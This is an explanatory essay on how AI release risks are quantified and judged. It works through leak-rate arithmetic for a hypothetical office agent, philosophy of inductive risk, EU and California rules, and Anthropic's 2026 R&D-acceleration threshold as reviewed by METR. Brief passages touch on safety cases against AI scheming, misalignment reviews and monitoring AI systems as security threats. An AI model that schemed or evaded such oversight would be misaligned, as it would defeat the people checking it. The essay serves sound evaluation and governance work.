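Readers may mistake a figure such as $102 million for a measurement and forget that it rests on guesses. A commenter called Fabien made a sharper version of this complaint in response to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post presenting SaferAI's approach. If experts easily agree on narrow questions but disagree about the total risk, Fabien argued, they must disagree about how the answers combine, and asking only the narrow questions "hides the massive uncertainty in an organizer-chosen model". Fabien would ask the experts directly about the total damage.

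The ransomware chain shows why the structure matters. If AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds, the chain gives damage of about $205 million a year. If more profitable attacks also draw in twice as many gangs, the damage is about $410 million. If firms instead respond with defences that halve the success rate, it falls back to $102 million. SaferAI's models treat the quantities as largely independent and leave out defenders' reactions, so the simulated ranges don't include the error this causes.

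The modellers accept much of this, but reply that experts asked about the total may each be imagining a different scenario, whereas a narrow question shows whether they really disagree. A chain also shows where the risk comes from, and so which defence to strengthen. They cite a textbook that refers to studies favouring breaking questions down, but acknowledge that the studies are old and may not apply to models like theirs.

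The main precedent for using expert estimates this way is nuclear power. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But its assumptions were explicit, so reviewers could dispute them one by one. It had also identified seemingly minor faults as a major source of risk, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with faults of that kind.

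The nuclear example gives a good reason to write the numbers down but less reason to trust them, because engineers can test valves and pumps to collect failure rates, and a reactor does not adapt when its defences improve. Fabien's objection could be tested by asking experts both ways and comparing the answers. SaferAI would like to do this but has so far lacked the time and money.

The office agent's team could do this in an afternoon. Before showing its experts the chain, the team would ask each of them how much attacks through the agent will cost over a year. If most say about $1 million and the chain gives $150,000, the team should find out what the experts are counting that the chain leaves out.

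## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The office agent's team has a limit on the leak rate, a range for how far real use could exceed it, and rough estimates for attacks. To get from these to a decision, the simplest method is to compare expected benefit with expected harm. If each task the agent completes is worth b and each leak costs c, release is worthwhile when

b > p × c, or p < b / c

where p is the leak rate in use. The ratio b / c is the break-even rate. Suppose a task is worth $1.

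| Cost of a leak | Break-even rate | Benefit in a day | Cost in a day at a leak rate of 0.33% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0.05% | $10,000 | $66,000 | Fail |
| $200 | 0.5% | $10,000 | $6,600 | Pass |

Both results come from the same transcripts. Even at $200 a leak, the agent passes only narrowly, because it would fail if the real leak rate were more than 1.5 times the tested limit.

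### What the break-even rate leaves open

Both prices could apply to the same leak. Suppose each leak costs the customer's firm $200 in staff time and apologies, and costs the person whose record was leaked another $1,800 in fraud and worry. A firm will release the agent if it counts only its own losses, but not if it counts everybody's.

Even when the total includes everyone, a gain to the firm can cancel a loss to a stranger. Suppose the full cost of a leak is $200. At a rate of 0.33%, the firm comes out $3,400 a day ahead, while the agent leaks about 12,000 records a year. The people in those records gain nothing, and nobody asked for their consent. The firm could compensate them, so that it bears the loss instead. Or it could cap the chance that any one person's record leaks in a year, however large the benefit. Anyone can apply either rule once it is written down, but the break-even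 formula can't be used to choose between them.

Multiplying by $2,000 also assumes that the harm has a price. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) discusses this problem for software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. A developer can count one missed cancer as equal to some number of false alarms, but doing so assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which is ethically controversial.

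Expected loss can be a poor guide when a single loss would be catastrophic. In the attack example, the experts' median estimate was a 1% chance each year of a theft costing $10 million. The expected loss is therefore $100,000 a year, far less than the benefit of $3.65 million a year, even if losing $10 million would bankrupt the firm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) mentions an established alternative, risk-bearing capacity, which is the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. This measure protects the organisation better than it protects anyone else, because a firm worth $5 million can lose only $5 million, however many people it harms.

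Somebody must also choose which leak rate to put into the formula. Expected harm depends on the average of the rates the team considers possible, and the 95% limit is deliberately higher than that average. With a flat prior, and allowing for leaks the grader misses, the average after 1,000 clean runs is about 0.11%. At $500 a leak, the break-even rate is 0.2%, so the agent passes if the team uses the average but fails if it uses the 95% limit.

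One reason to use the average is that the formula already includes the harm from a leak, so using the limit would count caution twice. But the average depends on a prior that the people in the records may not share, which is a reason to use the limit instead. The team should publish both results.

### Can the evidence be kept apart from the decision?

The calculation so far assumes that the team measures the leak rate and somebody else then decides what to do about it. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether measuring and deciding can be separated in this way.

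Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. In statistics, scientists make this choice when they set the confidence level.

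The office agent example supports Rudner's argument. At $200 a leak, the agent passes at 95% confidence, where its limit is 0.33%, but fails at 99%, where the limit is 0.51%. The agent and the transcripts are the same, and only the tolerance for a wrong answer has changed.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses, and should only report how probable they are. Suppose a sample from a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The resulting probability that the whole batch is clean might be high enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children. A single verdict accepting or rejecting the batch can't suit both the doctor and the vet, but each can make a separate decision if the scientist gives them the probability.

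This is good advice for the office agent's team. If a leak would cost one customer $200 and another $2,000, a single verdict of "safe enough" won't suit both, but both can use the published counts to decide whether the risk is acceptable to them.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so has already decided that the evidence for it is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either. He considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it, but he thought they could not rescue the idea that scientists accept hypotheses.

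To report 0.33%, the team has to assume, for example, that the grader catches nine leaks in ten and that the runs are independent. It could assign a probability to each assumption, but those probabilities would rest on further assumptions, and Rudner is right that the team has to stop somewhere. The team can still follow a weaker form of Jeffrey's advice by reporting results under several assumptions and letting each customer choose.

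Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, raises a problem that is harder to fix by reporting more. Inductive risk, a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argues that scientists also take this risk earlier, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Her examples come from studies of whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. With a stricter standard of statistical significance, researchers raise fewer false alarms but miss more real effects. To reduce both errors, they need a better experiment, such as one with more animals.

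People who use the results often don't see these earlier choices, so they can't weigh the consequences themselves. For the office agent, any one of several such choices would reverse the decision if each leak costs $200, which puts the break-even rate at 0.5%.

| Choice | Limit on the leak rate | Result at $200 a leak |
|---|---|---|
| The team's main analysis | 0.33% | Pass |
| Use 99% confidence instead of 95% | 0.51% | Fail |
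| Count the runs with the broken tool | 0.58% | Fail |
| Use the hierarchical model for repeated templates | 0.8% | Fail |
| Assume that real use doubles the leak rate | 0.67% | Fail |

A customer who receives only the first row would not know how fragile the pass is. Publishing the whole table lets the customer make four of these choices, but not all of them, because someone had to decide what counts as a leak before counting any.

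Douglas argues that values help determine how much evidence scientists should demand, but are not evidence themselves. The team may ask for more runs because leaks are harmful, but it may not label a doubtful run "clean" to meet a Monday launch date.

### Ways to draw the line

Regulators and firms have several ways to set an acceptable level of risk without putting a price on every harm.

One is a **fixed numerical limit**. Besides aviation's one in a billion per flight-hour, Ziosi and colleagues cite the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A fixed limit treats every developer alike, but it is useful only if testing can show whether a system meets it. Showing that the office agent leaks in no more than one in 100,000 tasks would take about 300,000 runs without a leak.

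Another principle is to keep risk **as low as reasonably practicable** (ALARP). It applies to risks that are neither intolerable nor low enough to ignore. At 0.33% and $200 a leak, the agent's leaks cost about $2.4 million a year. Suppose a check on outside addresses would cost $50,000 a year and stop half the leaks. The agent passes the break-even test without the check, but under ALARP the developer would have to add it. If the check cost $1 million, people could reasonably disagree about whether it was practicable.

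A third approach is **comparison with what already exists**. European transport regulation uses a principle called GAMAB, a French acronym for "globally at least as good", under which a new system may add no more risk than the existing state of the art. Somebody has to decide whether to compare rates or totals, because the two can give different answers. If clerks leak a record in 0.4% of tasks and an agent does so in 0.33%, the agent has the lower rate. But if the clerks handled 3,000 tasks a day and the agent handles 10,000, leaks rise from 12 a day to 33.

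AI developers measure risk against baselines such as human performance, their own previous model or competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can let total risk grow unnoticed. If each new model adds 10% to the risk of the one before, the risk after ten releases is 2.6 times the original, though each step looked small. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows comparison with other public models, noting that Google's own release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. If every developer reasons this way, none has a reason to add safeguards first, even though the reasoning may be correct for each release.

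Most leading AI developers rely on **capability thresholds**, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the listed levels poses an acceptable risk, because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to the harms in question. Thresholds are useful because testers can measure abilities before release. But harm also depends on attackers and defenders, which thresholds leave out, and the same ability is more dangerous when more criminals want to use it. Ziosi and colleagues add that thresholds work poorly for harms that performance tests don't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights. The office agent would probably stay below every capability threshold, since sending an email to the wrong person takes no dangerous ability.

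### What European rules leave to the provider

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". High-risk systems include many of those used in education, law enforcement and medical devices. Accuracy here means how well a system does its job, which can differ greatly from its share of correct answers. For example, melanoma is so rare that software which always answered "no melanoma" would nearly always be right, but it would miss every case.

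The Act doesn't say what level is appropriate. Providers choose the measures, justify them in technical documents and, in most cases, assess their own compliance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use melanoma software to show how much discretion this leaves. A provider could compare the software with a dermatologist, but would have to choose between an average dermatologist and the best one. Software that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform the dermatologist, while software that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might be acceptable at a lower level of performance.

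European standards bodies are drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness, which providers could use to demonstrate compliance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover procedure and leave the hard choices to providers. An amendment has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

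The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose models, is more detailed. Signatories define measurable tiers for each risk, based at least partly on what the model can do. They must include at least one tier that the model has not reached, and justify how the tiers keep both each risk and the overall risk acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, they must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. But signatories choose where to set the tiers, and their risk estimates may be as rough as "moderate" or "probability: unlikely".

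The code also requires an "appropriate" safety margin but doesn't say how large it should be. The margin allows for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model's abilities and safeguards that fail. If the office agent's developer decided that the measured limit must be no more than a fifth of the 0.5% break-even rate, it would need a limit of 0.1%, which takes about 3,300 clean runs. If it allowed half the break-even rate, it would need about 1,300. The code would require the developer to explain its choice, so a regulator could at least challenge the reasoning.

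According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### Gaps in current practice

Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out the safety margin and have little guidance on combining risks. Suppose the office agent's leaks cost $0.66 per task and its accidental deletions cost $0.40. Each cost is below the $1 benefit, so the agent passes if the harms are tested separately, but it fails if they are tested together because they total $1.06. Adding these harms is easy because both are in dollars. There is no agreed way to add a cyberattack to discrimination, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable.

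The review also questions cost-benefit analysis, which works poorly under deep uncertainty and for harms that are hard to quantify. One alternative, robust decision-making, comes from climate and disaster planning. Planners test each option against many plausible futures and look for an option that does tolerably well in most of them. Two futures are enough to illustrate this with the office agent.

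| Option | Daily result if leaks cost $200 and the rate is 0.33% | Daily result if leaks cost $2,000 and the rate is 3.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Release for 10,000 tasks a day | Gain of $3,400 | Loss of $650,000 |
| Start with 100 tasks a day | Gain of $34 | Loss of $6,500 |
| Do not release | 0 | 0 |

A small trial gives up most of the possible gain to make the possible loss much smaller, and it helps show which outcome to expect. Jeffrey observed that a skater who is unsure of the ice can't arrange to fall in only part way. A developer can often limit the loss by starting with a small trial, although Ziosi and colleagues say that methods of this kind remain largely untested for frontier AI.

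### Who may decide

The US aviation regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas AI developers mostly set their own limits. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most of their frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

Developers have some claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, since they know the system best and can act quickly. But they also profit from releasing it, and much of the harm may fall on other people. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and says it aims to balance safety with innovation, but people outside the company might balance them differently.

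In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind describes severe harms as those that significantly harm humanity, but leaves the exact threshold open. It says that for harms between everyday ones and the destruction of humanity, severity "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" but one for society, guided by its collective tolerance of risk.

The principle is sound, but it doesn't specify who represents society. DeepMind's safety case on scheming did not formally define severe harm, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that it also did not classify harms by type, likelihood or detectability. A society can answer such questions through legislation, but the EU's rules leave much of the decision to the provider.

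A regulator can impose the same limit on everyone and answer to the people at risk, but it may know less about the system and take longer to act. Some researchers cited by Ziosi and colleagues propose panels that include members of the public. Such a panel could judge how bad it is to have one's bank details leaked, but it would struggle to judge how much a simulated office differs from a real one.

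These are different questions, so different people can answer them. For the office agent, the people in the records could help set the cost of a leak, and a regulator could cap the number of leaks. The evaluators would estimate the rate, and a named manager at the customer's firm would decide whether to use the agent within the cap. The cost of a leak needs to be recorded before testing starts, because it determines how much testing is enough. At $200 a leak, the team needs about 660 clean runs to get its upper limit on the leak rate below break-even, and at $2,000 it needs about 6,700.

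## How developers have made and defended release decisions

Anyone who has the office agent's counts can redo the calculation and dispute the weight given to a leak. Developers of the most capable models also have to judge risks that are much harder to count, and they keep much of the evidence private. For example, Anthropic has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. It assessed the risk from automated research repeatedly in 2026, and the evaluation group METR reviewed two of the assessments with access to unpublished material.

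### A threshold for the pace of progress

The threshold is part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) explains why the company tracks automated research. Even under human control, very fast research could upset the balance of power within and between countries. If the AI systems doing the research had dangerous goals, they could cause catastrophic harm themselves.

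Anthropic has since updated the threshold. Zinner (2026) describes the version in force since July in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. There are two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubled pace, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate:

acceleration = current rate of progress / baseline rate

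An acceleration of 2 counts as a doubling. Anthropic compares the current rate with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help. The choice of baseline can change the result. Suppose a capability index rose by 10 points a year on average before AI helped much, by 12 a year in the fastest sustained stretch, and by 20 in the past year. The acceleration is 2 against the average but 1.67 against the fastest stretch.

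The division is simple, but the other conditions need judgement. AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic can also meet the threshold if it expects a doubling it has not yet observed.

The table sorts the main moves of the year into calculations, inferences and judgements.

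| When in 2026 | Move | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic counts the survey answers of 16 staff | Calculation |
| February | It concludes that its best model is far from fully automating research | Inference |
| February | It rates the risk "very low" | Judgement |
| Later review | METR finds this evidence inadequate, but agrees with the rating on other evidence | Inference, then judgement |
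| August | Anthropic reports an acceleration below a factor of 2 | Inference from several indicators |
| 5 November | METR obtains 1.97 from figures in the private version of the August report | Calculation |
| 5 November | METR considers it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold | Judgement |
| 9 November | Anthropic does not consider Claude Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold | Judgement |
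| 10 November | Anthropic declares the threshold met because of what it expects from future models | Inference (a forecast), then judgement |

### A survey of 16 people

By February, Anthropic's models did so well on its tests of research ability that another high score no longer showed how close a model was to automating research. Anthropic said it hoped to develop new methods. In the meantime, it based its case that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research mainly on a survey of 16 staff who used the model.

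METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR criticised the wider argument too, because AI could add to the danger by speeding up research substantially long before it automated research fully.

Suppose all 16 people had said that the model could not do a researcher's job. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence bound for zero failures would still allow up to 17% of similar staff to disagree. Leaving out the missing answer raises the limit to 18%, so the miscount matters less for the arithmetic than as a sign that nobody had checked a table with 16 rows.

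A larger survey would narrow those limits but would still measure opinions, and METR's own research shows that people can be wrong about even the direction of AI's effect on their speed. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now very old, and today's models may well save a lot of time.

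METR wrote that with only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. The later evidence supports the rating but not Anthropic's original argument for it, and it came too late to inform the release decision. A developer that relies on such evidence learns whether a model is safe only after releasing it, which is reasonable only if an early mistake would be small and somebody would notice it.

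METR published two versions of its review. The original covers the report as METR received it, and the updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends the original to readers. Keeping both is good practice because readers can see what was wrong with the argument at the time of the decision.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

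Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered models up to 15 July. By then the question had changed from whether a model could replace researchers to how much AI was speeding them up. Anthropic said publicly that early signs pointed to progress accelerating by less than a factor of 2.

METR could also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in that version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that the figures for one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have informed readers better than "less than 2".

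METR's wording is better. Both descriptions fit 1.97, but "less than 2" also fits 1.2, and a reader would plan differently for a company at 1.2. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, much smaller than any plausible error in the estimate.

In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. These positions are compatible, because a model can cross an early-warning threshold while the risk is still low, and researchers can consider a crossing plausible while leaning towards thinking it has not happened.

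### What METR could calculate

METR published its own estimate on the same day, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team read internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not ask to use the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this partly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The table shows how the estimate depends on the analysis.

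| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| Main analysis, allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other assumptions about how difficult the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 |

Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data roughly equally well. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic had progressed relatively slowly for a while before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

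People who accept the main analysis could still disagree about whether the result meets a threshold of 2. A rule that compares only the central estimate with the threshold gives "not met", because the estimate is below 2. A rule that requires the whole interval to lie above 2 gives the same answer. But a cautious rule, which treats the threshold as met unless the whole interval lies below 2, gives "met", because the interval includes 2. The cautious rule suits an early warning, where a false alarm does less harm than a missed one. Whoever chooses the rule should do so before seeing the estimate.

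METR then had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, and it subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out, however, that METR thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace had risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would have added 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, bringing the pace to 1.72 without the other factors. Readers can check this arithmetic but not all the evidence behind the 80%, because Anthropic redacted some of it.

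In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The polls also don't measure how much faster research progresses overall, since a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for computers to run the experiment.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tried to connect the two measures. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the private version. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling the overall pace would require finding them about two to three times as fast. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally in that search:

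rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power)

If computing power is fixed, a rate two to three times as high requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the multiple to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner, and notes that this is close to the staff's figure of 12.

That agreement is interesting but weak, because the equation is a guess. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the first step would give about 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour, rather than 4 to 9 times. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The researchers who leaned the other way were discussing July, while Cotra was writing in November, so the two views do not contradict each other.

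### Two verdicts in two days

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during this period, so it had to describe its risks in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

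In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In an amended filing a day later, Anthropic said the threshold had been met, basing this on its overall pace and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had seen from current ones.

Zinner rightly argues that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research. But this also makes a system card a poor place to assess the threshold. The second way of meeting it depends on progress across many models, so a document about a single release can't settle whether it has been met.

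A company has good reason to use expectations, because a benchmark trend appears only after the research behind it is finished, and waiting for one may mean acting too late. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a past result. In the filing, Anthropic does not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expects or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not describe because of Anthropic's redactions.

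Anthropic could let readers check the forecast later without revealing it now by giving a dated copy to an outside evaluator and agreeing to publish it once the models are old. If it had forecast an acceleration of 2.5 by the next summer and the result was 1.4, readers could take that error into account when judging its next forecast.

Meeting the threshold does not automatically stop a release. According to Zinner, the policy's plans for this stage include recording critical development work, using AI to look for security threats from staff and AI systems, and assessing models' alignment more systematically. The policy also makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. The filing says Anthropic is still "evaluating the implications", so deciding how to respond to the threshold is a separate judgement from deciding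 that the company has met it.

### The biological-weapons threshold

Anthropic also has thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons. One covers helping people with limited resources with known weapons. A higher one covers helping better-equipped groups with new weapons, and depends on whether a model could replace the rare expertise they would need. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from new weapons as "low" but with "substantial uncertainty", a less confident rating than it gave the other three risks in the report.

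Anthropic relied mostly on expert judgement when it decided that Claude Mythos 5.1 remained below the higher threshold. Experts tried to get useful help from the model and judged its strategic advice, ideas and technical guidance. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed with the decision but criticised its reliance on so few experts. They counted possibly fewer than ten, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

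If three experts drawn at random all found no useful help, up to 63% of similar experts might still find some, at 95% confidence. For ten experts the figure is 26%. These limits are too pessimistic for specialists chosen because they know exactly where weapons projects fail, since their findings are more informative than those of random experts. This argument depends on who the experts were and what they tried, so a developer has to describe both. The three psychiatrists who hardly agreed about AI advice show how much can depend on the choice of panel.

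The reviewers also questioned an automated test of RNA sequence design. The model was limited to one million tokens and two hours of tool use, while human participants could spend two to three hours. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, so the score may have understated the model's ability. They asked Anthropic to show how the score changed with more compute. This would let part of the dispute be settled by measurement, because a score that kept rising would show that the testers had stopped too soon.

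Their last criticism was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders an early version of the model to assess other risks. Repeating all the tests would be slow and expensive, but an outside expert could read the private transcripts and publish a conclusion, much as METR did for automated research.

For the lower threshold, Anthropic's case depends more on safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests. In August it disclosed that these classifiers had been off for contractors' conversations for 11 months, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict. Testing a classifier doesn't show whether it is switched on everywhere it should be, so a judgement about safeguards also requires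 evidence of where they are running.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, divides release decisions among three groups. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to accept it, and a committee of the board oversees the process and can reverse the decision.

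Google's 2025 framework assigns the decision to what it calls the appropriate corporate governance bodies. Once a model reaches a critical capability level for misuse, these bodies must find the safety case adequate before Google makes the model generally available. Google names several internal councils as examples, so it is harder than at OpenAI to tell which people would be accountable for a particular release.

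| Developer | Who decides | Main evidence | A decision under uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | In February 2026, it treated the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity without definitive proof |
| Google DeepMind | Corporate governance bodies | Capability tests with early-warning levels, then a safety case | In 2025, it found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and released it |

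The two companies handled doubt differently. OpenAI acted as if its model had reached the threshold and applied the stronger safeguards. Google acted as if its model had not, but sped up work on safeguards in case a later version did. Google's approach is reasonable if the gap between the warning and the critical level is wide enough. OpenAI's approach doesn't depend on that gap, but it may place burdensome restrictions on a model that is not dangerous.

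The developers' thresholds also differ. Progress can meet OpenAI's most severe threshold for self-improvement if a model generation takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024 and the faster pace lasts several months. Progress at twice the usual pace could meet Anthropic's threshold but would fall well short of OpenAI's. If one company reports "threshold met" and another reports "threshold not met", the difference may therefore reflect their definitions more than their models.

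### What a written judgement needs

Outsiders can check a judgement only if they know what the decision-maker claimed and why. A short record can give this in six entries. The table shows these entries for a cautious start with the office agent, and what is public about Anthropic's determination of 10 November.

| Entry | Office agent | Anthropic's determination |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A trial at 100 tasks a day is worth the risk | Anthropic has met its threshold for the pace of progress |
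| Evidence | No confirmed leaks in 1,000 runs, two in all 1,200 | The overall rate of progress, and forecasts that remain private |
| Assumptions | Leaks are at most ten times as common in use as in the test, and cost at most $2,000 each | The filing gives no models, amounts or dates |
| Dissent | One evaluator wanted the broken tool repaired first | For July, METR reported that most researchers leaned the other way |
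| Decider | A named manager at the customer's firm | "We" |
| What would change it | Any leak pauses the trial until the manager has reviewed it | Anthropic continues to assess the data |

Agreement among all five reviewers justifies more confidence than agreement among three of the five, so a record of the decision is more useful if it includes dissent. This entry is easy to leave out because a company usually wants to present one position. METR reported that its team was not unanimous and that an acceleration factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. A reader learns more from this than from "about twice as fast" alone. If staff would otherwise keep quiet, the record can give dissenters' reasons without their names.

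The last entry works best with a number and a date, because "We will monitor the situation" is compatible with any later decision. Even if the office agent leaked in only one task in 2,000, it would have a 78% chance of at least one leak in 30 days at 100 tasks a day. The manager should therefore expect to pause the trial, and should decide in advance who reads the transcript and what would justify restarting.

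Even a complete record can be poor, so somebody has to check, for example, that the manager would learn of a leak.

### Opaque judgement and redaction

Cotra objects to a system in which evaluators visit a company and report only a verdict. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra argues that much of the talk about verifying companies' claims is premature because the science of how people could lose control of AI is too young. In Cotra's view, evaluators should first produce much more evidence, by forming hypotheses and finding ways to test them, and publish as much of it as they can.

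Cotra gives three reasons. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they learn about mainly through public documents because legal and social barriers make private sharing with competitors difficult. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire friendly ones.

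The third reason seems the strongest, since a careless evaluator's verdict can look exactly like a careful one's. Cotra says that a careful reader of METR's investigation of a security incident at Hugging Face, an AI company, could interpret it about as well as Cotra can. The November assessment of Anthropic did not meet that standard, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

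Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were also commercially sensitive. The safety reason is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the risk that the threshold is meant to track. But the commercial reason covers the same material, so an outsider can't tell which reason justified a particular deletion.

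A developer can often withhold a secret and still publish some of the evidence. It could replace an exact figure with a range, publish a ratio without the underlying quantities, or release the data after a year. The August report could have described the result as "an estimate just below 2, with a real chance of more" without revealing any method. METR usefully published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where its conclusions depend on trust.

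The terms of a review also affect how strong its evidence is. For an October review of a different section of the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not do so or redact anything. Readers can't know about reviews that a developer blocked, so the right to veto weakens the evidence from every favourable review that is published. In November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to state whether its findings depended on the redacted information.

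Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from its management, could also have requested an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI considers the risk reports valuable but warns that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

### What California requires

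The main US law on such disclosures is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the power to check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

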